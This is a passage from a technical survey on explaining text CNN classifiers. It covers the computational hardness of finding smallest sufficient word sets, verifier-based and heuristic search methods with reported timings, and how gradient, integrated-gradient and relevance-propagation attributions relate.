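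A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Set cover, vertex cover and finding a group of mutual friends are all NP-complete. Finding a smallest sufficient set in a text CNN under deletion is also NP-complete, by the construction above, when we phrase it as a yes-or-no question about size.

Testing whether a given set of words is robustly sufficient is a problem in coNP, which means that a "no" can be checked quickly. A single replacement of the other words that changes the class proves that the set isn't sufficient. We can show that this test can be hard for a text CNN by reversing the output of the covering network, so that the weights are −1 and the constant is m − ½. We start with a text of filler words that no filter responds to, and allow any of the covering words in r of its places. The class changes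 only if r words can cover all m filters. To confirm that the remaining filler words are sufficient, we must confirm that no such cover exists, so even testing one set is hard here.

Looking for the smallest robust set combines the two difficulties. We ask whether there is a set of words of a given size that keeps the class the same for every replacement of the other words. This is like asking whether a chess player has a move that works against every possible reply. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Most researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

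All these claims of difficulty assume that P and NP are different, which nobody had proved by early December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe they differ. They add that even a proof that P equals NP might not supply an algorithm fast enough to use. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%.

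The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that the time to solve 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, must grow exponentially with the number of variables n. A month earlier, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) had refuted this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. P ≠ NP would therefore rule out a polynomial-time search for the smallest sufficient set, but it would not imply that the search must take time proportional to 2^N.

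The refutation has had no practical effect on such searches so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider analysed a similar algorithm that OpenAI announced the same month. The algorithm amounts to trying every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

### Results for neural networks in general

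In 2020, Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to explain the decisions of different types of classifier. Each feature was either present or absent, and they used the robust treatment, so a feature outside the set could take either value.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest flipping set? | in P | in P | NP-complete |
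| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | in P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |

The last column holds because a network can compute any logical formula. If x is 0 or 1, then ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x". If all the inputs are 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) is 1 if all n inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and". We can build every other logical operation from these two, so we can turn hard questions about formulas into questions about networks. Similarly, each filter in the covering network computes an "or" over the words, and the output layer computes an "and" over the filters.

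Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees, which many people regard as easy to interpret. The difficulty is therefore not special to neural networks. We can follow one decision down a tree at a glance, but being able to follow a computation doesn't mean we can quickly find its smallest sufficient set.

All the hardness results hold even for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues also used a finer classification, which counts the size of the flipping set separately from the size of the network. Under this classification and a further unproved assumption, they found that flipping sets are harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, as long as the weights don't have too many digits.

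In 2025, Bassan and colleagues extended the results to features with any range of values, including continuous ones, and to all three treatments. For ReLU networks, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete under the baseline treatment and Σ₂ᵖ-complete under the robust one. The probabilistic treatment is harder than NP for a different reason, because checking a set exactly requires knowing what share of all replacements preserve the class. In practice we can estimate that share by sampling, though we still have to search through the sets. A thousand random replacements usually give the share to within about three percentage points, which is enough to tell whether a set is sufficient unless the true share is close to the required one.

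Related problems arise in the search for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Bassan, Huang and Katz cite their paper in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) among work showing that many explanations with guarantees are hard to compute, and usually harder for complex models.

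### Settling for a set that is nearly the smallest

A set slightly larger than the smallest would be good enough for most purposes, but for neural networks in general, it is hard to guarantee even a rough approximation.

Returning all n words of a text gives a set at most n times as large as the smallest, if the smallest has at least one word. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues proved that, under the baseline and probabilistic treatments, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. When ε is small, this factor is almost n, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better factor than returning the whole text does, unless P = NP. For robust sets, they proved a similar result for factors just below the square root of n.

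Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, found the probabilistic version almost as intractable for decision trees. With 10,000 features and an ε of 0.25, for example, the task is to distinguish cases where some set of at most 10 features preserves the class at least 75% of the time from cases where no set of fewer than 9,990 features preserves it even 25% of the time. No polynomial-time algorithm can always do this as trees grow, unless the satisfiability problem for logical formulas has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, one whose running time grows roughly like n^(log n). The 2^o(n) bound from October 2026 is much weaker than that, so it doesn't undermine this result.

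Bassan and colleagues (2026) compare explanations of single decisions with explanations of a whole model. For a single decision by a neural network, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded multiple of the smallest size unless P = NP, even when the other features have only one possible replacement. For a whole model, where we average over a fixed dataset and look for one set of features that usually determines the class, a simple greedy algorithm has an approximation guarantee if the features are independent.

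This positive result is of limited use for text. A text CNN's input features are word positions, and a set such as "the third and the eighth word" rarely means the same thing in two reviews. The result also leaves the original question open, because a person contesting a decision wants to know about one text.

### How much of this applies to real texts

All the hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm handles every network and every text, but the difficult cases may be rare. In the covering network, the decision depends on every filter at once, and nobody trains a classifier to behave that way. In the six-word review, one word is sufficient, and finding it takes at most six tests. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. Computational Complexity notes more broadly that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that solve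 the instances people care about.

The objection is sound, but it does not show that typical texts are easy. Bassan and colleagues (2025) accept that their theorems don't directly determine how long practical methods take. They also observe that many such methods scale poorly, and that some keep the problem manageable by shrinking the input or choosing decisions with a large margin. Close decisions, which people have most reason to contest, could well be harder.

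Finding the smallest sufficient set by deletion is easy for short texts, such as the sentences in Kim's 2014 experiments, despite the theorems about how the work grows with length. Caching the slot scores would greatly reduce the 17 minutes needed for 20 words. Under the robust treatment, though, even a short text can have an enormous number of replacements. If we keep one word of the six-word review and let the other five places hold any word from a vocabulary of 18,160, there are about 2 × 10^21 possibilities to rule out. With filters of width one, we can avoid checking them all in simple cases, such as the one where we needed only the score of the harshest complaint, but not in every case.

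A long text may also have a small sufficient set, so it can help to test small sets first. A 50-word text has about 2.4 million sets of up to five words, and testing them all takes 40 minutes at a millisecond each. There are 13.4 billion sets of up to ten words, which would take about five months. Even someone who finds a sufficient set of ten words on the first try still has to rule out 3.2 billion smaller sets to know that it is the smallest.

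The structure of the network can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose, as in vertex cover, that each filter responds to only two words and that the set must include at least one of them for every filter. We can pick a filter with neither word in the set yet and try adding each one in turn. Searching for a set of ten words this way takes at most 2^10, or 1,024, sequences of choices, instead of checking 13.4 billion sets. Trained filters respond to many words to different degrees, so the search can't be narrowed as neatly.

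### Asking for less than the smallest set

We could also settle for a subset-minimal set, meaning a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. In the text about trees, "ash fir yew" is subset-minimal because removing any of the three words uncovers a filter, although "oak elm" is smaller. Under the robust treatment, we can find a subset-minimal set by going through the words once and dropping each one that the decision doesn't need. This takes one check per word, although each check may be hard.

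The resulting set can be much larger than the smallest one. A text might contain one word that covers all 300 filters and 300 other words that each cover a different filter. If we drop the word that covers them all first, we end up with the other 300 and can't remove any of them.

Under deletion, dropping words one at a time may not even produce a subset-minimal set. Suppose a network has a constant of −1.2 and "superb" adds 1.7. "Intense" and "relentless" each add 2 through their own filters, but both also score 3 on a filter that counts against the class. Max pooling counts that 3 only once, so the three words together total 1.5. Deleting any one of them makes the total negative, so the search stops with all three, even though "superb" alone would total 0.5.

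| Words kept | Margin |
|---|---|
| superb, intense, relentless | 1.5 |
| intense, relentless | −0.2 |
| superb, relentless | −0.5 |
| superb, intense | −0.5 |
| superb | 0.5 |

The procedure stops without removing any of the three words, because removing any one would leave an insufficient set, even though "superb" alone is sufficient. This can't happen under the robust treatment, where adding words to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. The probabilistic treatment lacks this property, and Bassan and colleagues proved that under it, even a subset-minimal set is NP-hard to find for neural networks.

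Building a set greedily, by always adding the word that raises the margin most, works better in the special case where all filters have width one and none counts against the predicted class. Adding a word then never lowers the margin, and the more words we already have, the less a new one can add. Functions with the second property are called submodular, and Bassan and colleagues cite a guarantee for them that Wolsey proved in 1982. If scores are 0 or 1, as in the covering network, the greedy set is at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m times as large as the smallest, where m is the number of filters. This factor is about 6.3 for 300 filters and grows only logarithmically with m.

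Greedy choice can still miss the smallest set. In the text about trees, it picks "ash" first because "ash" covers four filters, and then needs two more words, although "oak" and "elm" would have been enough. The gap can widen in larger networks. With 254 filters, two words might be enough, each covering a different 127, while seven other words split the same filters into groups of 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. If each of the first two words covers half of every group, greedy choice picks all seven of the others.

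Most trained text CNNs don't meet the conditions for the guarantee. They usually have some filters that count against the predicted class, as in the electronics network described earlier, so adding a word can lower the margin. Wider filters can violate the conditions even without negative weights, because two words can add more together than separately. If an n-gram in the set already scores 1.5 for a filter, two neighbouring words with slot scores of 1 each add nothing separately, but together they raise the pooled value to 2. A greedy search that looks one word ahead would therefore find no gain from adding either.

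## Algorithms that search for sufficient words, and how long they take

The hitting-set method searches for the smallest sufficient set of words. It doesn't have to test every subset, because one failed candidate can rule out many others. To test a candidate, it uses a verifier, a program that keeps the candidate's words fixed and checks whether any allowed change to the other words alters the class. The verifier either proves that no such change exists or returns one, called a counterexample.

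### Ruling out many sets at once

Suppose a counterexample changes only the words in a set D. Every sufficient set must then contain at least one word from D, because otherwise the same change would still be possible and would still alter the class. A set that contains a word from D "hits" D. The method repeats these steps:

1. Propose a smallest set of words that hits every set collected so far.
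2. Ask the verifier whether any allowed change of the other words alters the class.
3. If so, collect the set of words that the counterexample changed and return to step 1. If not, stop.

The verifier has proved that the final set is sufficient. Any smaller set would miss at least one of the collected sets, so it can't be sufficient.

Suppose each word of the six-word review that is outside the proposed set can be either kept or deleted. The search starts with no constraints, so it first proposes the empty set. The verifier finds that deleting "superb" and "wonderful" gives a margin of −2, so every sufficient set must include at least one of them. The search next proposes one of the two, say "superb". With "superb" kept, no deletion can bring the margin below 1, so the search ends after two calls to the verifier.

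Counterexamples that change few words are the most useful because they rule out more. Deleting all six words also loses the decision, with a margin of 0, but that counterexample rules out very little. If the verifier had always returned the largest counterexample, the method might have tried "acting", "music", "dull" and "ending" before "superb", making six calls in total.

The hardness results still apply to this method. In the text "oak elm ash fir yew", the sets to hit are {oak, ash}, {oak, fir}, {elm, ash} and {elm, yew}, and finding the smallest set that hits them all is the covering problem again. The hope is that a few counterexamples will be enough. The argument also fails under plain deletion, because the words outside the chosen set must all be removed together.

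The collected sets are flipping sets, so the method connects the two kinds of explanation. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that this connection still holds when features may change only within a limited distance. The subset-minimal sufficient sets are exactly the subset-minimal sets that share at least one feature with every flipping set, and the subset-minimal flipping sets are related to the sufficient sets in the same way.

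### A test on reviews and tweets

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test on text CNNs in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*. They searched for the smallest sets of words sufficient for a sentiment network's decision, and some of their networks were convolutional with max pooling. They chose 40 texts from each of three datasets: film-review sentences from SST, longer reviews from IMDB, and tweets.

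If any word could replace any other, most explanations would consist of the whole text. La Malfa and colleagues therefore let each word vector move only within a neighbourhood. In one version, each number in the vector can change by up to ε. In the other, which they mostly used, the vector can move anywhere in the smallest box around the vectors of the word's k nearest neighbours. If a word has the vector (0, 0) and its neighbours have (1, 0) and (0, 1), this box also includes (1, 1), which may not be the vector of any word. A set of words that is sufficient for every point in the boxes is also sufficient when only neighbouring words can be substituted, but a smaller set might have been enough in that case.

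They used two existing verifiers. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones. Neurify handled convolutional networks more efficiently but accepted only inputs arranged in a square grid.

A second search algorithm is based on minimum satisfying assignments. A minimum satisfying assignment fixes the fewest variables needed to make a logical formula true whatever values the others take. The algorithm looks for the largest set of words that can all vary without changing the class, and the remaining words are the explanation. It takes one word at a time, tries both freeing and fixing it, and abandons any branch that can't beat the largest set found so far. In the six-word review, at most five words can be free, which leaves either "superb" or "wonderful" as the explanation.

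The plain hitting-set method often failed to finish when the allowed changes were large. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added sparse attacks, a random search for counterexamples that change as few words as possible. They printed the running times for five texts that show its effect, in seconds and with a limit of two hours:

| Text | ε | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Satisfying assignments |
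|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 88 | 9 | 48 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 115 | 10 | 0.4 |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | time-out | 79 | 0.8 |
| a tweet about a day of chores | 0.1 | time-out | 1,521 | 0.4 |
| a tweet asking for a reply | 0.05 | time-out | 159 | 931 |

Neither algorithm is always faster, and the length of a text poorly predicts how long it will take. In a broader comparison, the average time rose steeply with the size of the allowed changes, ε. At an ε of 0.01, it was 8 seconds with satisfying assignments and 64 seconds with hitting sets. At 0.1, it was 42 minutes with satisfying assignments and 59 minutes with hitting sets, with a spread almost as large as the averages. The average explanation grew only from 5 words to 7.5.

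At an ε of 0.1, the smallest sufficient set for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was already all ten words. This answer is correct, but it shows more about how sensitive the network is than about which words mattered.

These networks were small, with at most six layers, about 20,000 parameters and five numbers per word vector. By comparison, the filters alone in Kim's 2014 network have 360,000 weights. The largest model that La Malfa and colleagues could explain took 100 words as input, but it was fully connected. Their printed explanations for convolutional networks are for 25-word inputs.

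One call to the verifier can answer some questions, such as whether a decision depends on a director's name. We fix all the other words and let only the name vary. If the class can change, every sufficient set must include the name, because under the robust treatment an insufficient set has no sufficient subsets. La Malfa and colleagues found several decisions that depended on names, including one that involved "Derrida".

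They also checked explanations from Anchors, a 2018 method that samples replacements for the words outside a set and accepts the set if the class rarely changes. On their convolutional networks, the Anchors sets kept the class for 99.5% of samples on SST and 97.1% on Twitter, but none of the SST sets and only 5.4% of the Twitter sets were robustly sufficient. Both results can hold because a set fails if the class changes at even one point in the box, whether or not a real word lies there. When a set failed, the search could find the fewest words to add to make it pass.

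### Shortcuts without a verifier

Some methods are much faster but give no proof. In 2018, Carter and colleagues proposed sufficient input subsets, or SIS, which Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze describe as minimal sets of features that produce the same decision when all the others are missing. SIS uses backward selection. It repeatedly deletes the word whose loss lowers the margin least, until no words are left. Then it restores the words in reverse order until the original class returns.

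For a 50-word text, backward selection needs at most 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 tests. In a text CNN with one layer of filters and cached slot scores, all these tests together take about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes. But the resulting set may not be the smallest, and may even contain a smaller sufficient set. In the earlier example with "superb", "intense" and "relentless", backward selection deletes "superb" first and has to restore all three words, although "superb" alone is sufficient.

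In 2020, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze took a different shortcut for text CNNs, switching off winning n-grams instead of deleting words. They switch off an n-gram by setting the pooled value of every filter that selected it to zero. They leave n-grams that count against the predicted class in place and rank the supporting ones by relevance propagation. Then they switch off the supporting n-grams, starting with the least relevant, until the class changes. The n-grams still needed to keep the original class form the sufficient set. Each n-gram must stay off while the next is tested, because their definition requires all the others to be off at once.

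This search takes one forward pass, one pass to compute the relevance scores and at most one small test per supporting n-gram. Their largest networks had 120 filters, so the search needed at most 120 tests, each starting from the pooled vector instead of the words. If there are two classes and only a weighted sum follows the pooling, such a search can guarantee the smallest set of n-grams, because the effects of switching off n-grams add up, as word weights do in a linear model. A hidden layer after the pooling removes this guarantee.

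The search is so easy because it asks about a modified network instead of a modified text. If we switch off "superb" in the six-word review, filter A drops to 0 and the margin to −2, because "wonderful" can't take its place. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze call an n-gram necessary if switching it off alone changes the class, so "superb" counts as necessary. But deleting the word "superb" leaves the review positive. (The printed loop in their algorithm for necessary n-grams would never start, apparently because of a misprint, but the definition is clear.)

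Their results can still point to a real fault. One network classified "Not frightening in the least and barely comprehensible" as negative, with "not" as a sufficient feature. They then changed the ending to "very realistic" to make the review positive. The network still classified it as negative, and "not" was now both sufficient and necessary. When they deleted "not" from the text, the network classified the review as positive. This deletion is better evidence than the switched-off filters because it tests the original network on a real sentence. They attributed the error to the small training set of 2,250 sentences. A year later, La Malfa and colleagues found a similar fault in a network that relied on "not" to classify "not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative.

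### Faster proofs

Other researchers still use the verifier but don't search for the smallest set. *VeriX* (2022) drops features one at a time, as described earlier, calling the verifier once for each. If the verifier times out on some features, the resulting set is still sufficient but may not be subset-minimal.

Words that pass when tested separately can't always be dropped together. In the six-word review, we can delete either "superb" or "wonderful", but not both. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces a successor to VeriX that tests groups of features together. If a group passes, the algorithm can drop all its features after a single call. If it fails, the algorithm splits the group and tries again. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses parallel checks to find flipping sets. Listing up to 100 of them per image took 253 seconds on average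 for a network that recognises traffic signs and 7,133 seconds for one that recognises handwritten digits.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) chooses the whole group by calculation. It first computes a linear lower bound on the margin, which gives the most that each feature could lower the bound by varying. Suppose the bound is 1 when nothing varies and four features could lower it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The first three can then all vary at once, because together they lower it by at most 0.9. With several rival classes, the reductions must stay within a separate limit for each rival, and the choice becomes a packing problem. If the bound is too loose, the method cannot let any feature vary, even where doing so would not have changed the network's decision. The method produced smaller explanations in less time than the VeriX successor on medium and large image networks.

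*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) makes the network smaller instead. Its method merges neurons that behave similarly and replaces exact outputs with intervals wide enough to cover the error. Any set that is sufficient for the small network is then also sufficient for the original. If a set fails, the method tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample doesn't change the original's decision, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds, the average explanation of a digit shrank from 409 to 204 of the 784 pixels.

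They also checked how often less computationally intensive methods gave provably sufficient explanations of the same images. For digits, 25% of the sets from Anchors and 22% of those from SIS passed. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the figures were only 3% and 0%. SIS was no faster on the digits, though, taking 323 seconds per image.

In their one language test, on short medical texts, both the old and the new method produced explanations in about 0.7 seconds. However, the network had few nonlinear units, and the features were apparently numbers in a sentence embedding, not words.

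Consecutive calls to the verifier differ very little, and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, exploit this. When they add a feature to those that may vary, they start from the closest thing to a counterexample so far and change only the new feature. They also reuse parts of the previous proof. For a network with 100 ReLUs that classified photographs, this reduced the average time from 468 seconds with one feature at a time, or 198 with groups, to 14. Their times for handwritten digits show how the cost grows with the network:

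| ReLUs in the network (approximate) | Time per image | Pixels in the explanation, out of 784 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 seconds | 71 |
| 100 | 48 seconds | 83 |
| 25,000 | 10 minutes | 255 |
| 230,000 | 74 minutes | 457 |

The allowed changes were larger for the bigger networks, so network size isn't the only cause. For the two largest, the verifier also had a limit of 60 seconds per question. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban therefore report separately the pixels for which it found a counterexample and those for which it found no answer. In the largest network, it found no answer for 249 of the 457 pixels, so the true explanation may be much smaller.

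A text CNN of Kim's size would fall between the second and third rows. The maximum of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), so on a 50-word text, the 300 maxima amount to 13,800 ReLUs. The comparison is rough, because a network with one layer of filters may be easier to verify than a deeper one with as many ReLUs. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested only images, and they warn that the methods may need substantial changes for language because it is discrete. Small networks remain common in this research. For example, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and a limit of five minutes per explanation.

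### Training a network to select its own words

Instead of searching after training, one can train a network to output a sufficient set together with its decision. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur add a second output that gives every word a score between 0 and 1, and the words above a threshold form the set. During training, the network processes each text twice, the second time with the other words masked. Training then minimises

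L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

The first term penalises wrong classes, the second penalises a change of class after masking, and the third penalises high word scores, which keeps the set small. The weights λ and ξ determine how much each term counts. Raising ξ gives smaller sets, but fewer of them are sufficient.

They tested this in 2025 on BERT, using IMDB reviews and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide how the two are logically related. The figures below are for masking words by replacing them with BERT's own mask token.

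| Method | Dataset | Time per text | Share of the text kept | Sets that preserved the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | IMDB | 22 s | 1.1% | 39.6% |
| SIS | IMDB | 15 s | 22.6% | 97.9% |
| Trained output | IMDB | about 0.001 s | 29.0% | 98.1% |
| Anchors | SNLI | 95 s | 10.0% | 40.2% |
| SIS | SNLI | 23 s | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Trained output | SNLI | about 0.001 s | 39.0% | 95.9% |

The trained network was far faster than the searches, but it chose larger sets of words. Its sets were hardly more reliable than those from SIS on IMDB, but much more reliable on SNLI. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur masked with random words instead of the placeholder, the network kept about half of each text.

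Accuracy fell by 0.89% on IMDB and 0.32% on SNLI with the placeholder, and by 0.87% and 0.61% with random words. It fell by as much as 4.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training took twice as much computation as usual, and more when the masking required a search for the hardest changes.

A program can check a set under placeholder masking with one more forward pass, so it can detect the 2% of IMDB reviews for which the set fails. Checking whether a much smaller set would have been enough takes more computation. The approach also requires retraining, so it can't explain a decision that an existing classifier made. The retrained network may reach the same class for different reasons.

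## Gradients and relevance propagation

Computing an attribution, a score for each word, doesn't require retraining the classifier or searching through sets of words. Most methods run the network backward, from the margin to the word vectors. One such run takes no more computation than a few forward passes, even though a deep network has far too many routes from its inputs to its output for a computer to follow them one at a time.

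### How a backward pass covers every path

A path leads from one input number through one unit in each layer to the output. If every unit connects to 300 units in the layer below, a network with six layers of connections has 300^6, or about 7 × 10^14, paths to a single output, but only about 450,000 connections. Satkiewicz notes in *Pulling back the curtain on ReLU networks* (2025) that adding layers multiplies the number of paths but only adds to the number of weights.

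A backward pass exploits the fact that many paths share their later stretches. In a small network, an input x might feed two units, a and b, which both feed two further units, c and d, which feed the output:

| Path | Product of the weights |
|---|---|
| x → a → c → output | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| x → a → d → output | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 |
| x → b → c → output | 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 |
| x → b → d → output | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

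The products add up to 17, so a small increase in x raises the output by 17 times as much, as long as every unit stays above zero. Following the paths separately takes eight multiplications, while a backward pass takes six. The backward pass starts at the output, where c has a weight of 2 and d a weight of 1. It computes 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 for a and 4 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 7 for b, then 2 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 17 for x. A second input that also feeds a and b would need only two more multiplications, because the 5 and the 7 are already known, whereas following its paths would take another eight. In the six-layer network, a backward pass needs about 450,000 multiplications to cover all 7 × 10^14 paths.

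The gradient is how fast the output changes with each input number. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a sum over paths through the network, with one extra factor for each nonlinear step. For a ReLU, the factor is 1 if the unit is above zero and 0 otherwise, so paths through an inactive unit contribute nothing. With max pooling, only paths through the winning n-gram contribute.

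The number of paths doesn't explode in a text CNN with one layer of filters. For a 50-word text, Kim's 2014 network makes 16.86 million multiplications between word vectors and filters, and each starts exactly one path to the margin. Max pooling leaves at most 360,000 of these paths open. Following the computation backward therefore can't be what makes such a network laborious to explain.

We could also estimate a gradient by slightly changing the input numbers one at a time and rerunning the network after each change. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) points out that this takes n + 1 runs for n inputs and is only approximate. A 50-word text with 300 numbers per word would need 15,001 forward passes. In 1983, Baur and Strassen proved that computing the exact gradient of a function built from ordinary arithmetic takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function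 itself, however many inputs it has. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a typical factor of two to three.

The slopes of ReLU and max pooling jump at some inputs. In *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) extended the result to networks that contain these operations. Their bound counts each operation together with its derivative as one, then adds a multiplication and an addition for each of the operation's inputs, so the product of two numbers counts as 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Where two n-grams tie for the maximum, no single gradient exists, and software picks a value. The bound covers these values too, although Bolte and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a true gradient at a given input is NP-hard.

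### From a gradient to a score for each word

The plain gradient of the margin contains 300 numbers for each word, which sensitivity analysis squares and adds to get one score. In the six-word review, the gradient for "superb" consists of filter A's weights, and it would be the same for any other word that won filter A, however narrowly. Squaring also removes the sign, so "dull" gets a positive score even though it counts against the predicted class. Moreover, a gradient describes very small changes, and Covert and Lee (2022), in the lecture *Propagation-based explanations*, note that small changes mean nothing for discrete features. Moving the vector of "superb" slightly doesn't produce another word.

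Gradient times input multiplies each number in a word's vector by the margin's gradient with respect to that number, then adds the products. This estimates how much the margin would fall if we set the word's vector to zero. For "superb", the gradients are filter A's weights, so the sum is the filter's score of 3. "Dull" gets −2, and the other words get 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the average gradient on the way from a baseline x' to the actual input x:

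IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i] dα

F is the output we want to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x' to 1 at the input x. The baseline stands for the absence of information. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing every word with a zero vector. They admit that the result isn't a valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property called completeness. In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is far off, the program needs more steps.

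Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output as the relevance to distribute and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. One common rule is

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] R_j

where z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j, z_j is the total that unit j received, and R_j is the relevance of unit j. The small number ε is a stabiliser that prevents division by numbers close to zero. At max pooling, Arras and colleagues pass all of a filter's relevance to its winning n-gram.

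*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a related method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the actual input and a reference input, then distributes the difference between the two outputs instead of the output for the actual input.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
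| Relevance propagation | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with m steps | m | m |

### When these methods equal the trace

Suppose a text CNN has one layer of filters and no bias terms, and we multiply every word vector by the same α between 0 and 1. This multiplies every n-gram score, the pooled values and the margin by α. The order of the scores does not change, so each filter keeps the same highest-scoring n-gram. The gradient depends only on which n-grams are selected and which filters are above zero, so it is the same all the way from the zero baseline to the text. Its average along that path therefore equals its final value, and integrated gradients gives the same result as gradient times input.

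Both methods also give the same scores as the trace. The gradient for a word is the sum of the filter weights for its slots in the winning n-grams, each multiplied by the filter's output weight. Multiplying this by the word's vector gives the word's slot scores times the output weights, which is the formula for r(w) given earlier. In the review, all three methods assign +3 to "superb", −2 to "dull" and 0 to the rest. Integrated gradients with fifty steps would give the same scores as gradient times input but take fifty times the computation.

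Relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient times input if ε is zero. A filter with pooled value p_j and output weight w_j receives relevance w_j p_j. A word with slot score s gets a fraction s / p_j of that relevance, so p_j cancels and the word receives w_j s. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that this cancellation happens at every layer of a network with ReLUs and max pooling, so the two methods are equivalent at any depth.

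The stabiliser disturbs this slightly. Suppose two words have slot scores of 3 and −2.9, and the filter has an output weight of 1. With ε = 0.01, the words get 2.73 and −2.64, which sum to 0.09 instead of 0.1. Arras and colleagues correct the total by also dividing the stabiliser among the inputs, but the individual scores still differ from 3 and −2.9. Gradient times input never divides, so it needs no stabiliser. For this reason, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends it for applying the rule in linear layers.

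### What constants and hidden layers change

A negative constant can keep a filter at zero for part of the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose filter A had a constant of −1, so that "superb" produced a pooled value of 2. Gradient times input would still give "superb" +3 and the constant −1, as a trace does. With integrated gradients, the filter stays at zero for the first third of the path, until the word's score exceeds 1, so "superb" gets only 3 × ⅔ = 2. The constant has no separate term because its effect is included in the word's 2.

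The methods also divide the output of a hidden layer differently. For the hidden unit in the earlier example, which computed ReLU(3 + 2 − 4) = 1, they split the 1 as follows:

| Method | Filter A | Filter C | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| Relevance propagation with the constant divided equally | 1 | 0 | none |

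The last row uses the formula of Arras and colleagues, which assigns half of the −4 to each filter. Each of the three rows adds up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved that gradient times input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline in networks of any depth made of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, provided they have no bias terms. They then trained three image classifiers with and without bias terms. The two methods differed by 79% to 98% on average in the networks with bias terms, and by at most 1.2% in those without. Removing the bias terms lowered top-five accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Someone who plans to explain a classifier could therefore train it without bias terms, if a check shows that accuracy doesn't suffer, and get integrated gradients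 from a single backward pass.

### Tests on text CNNs

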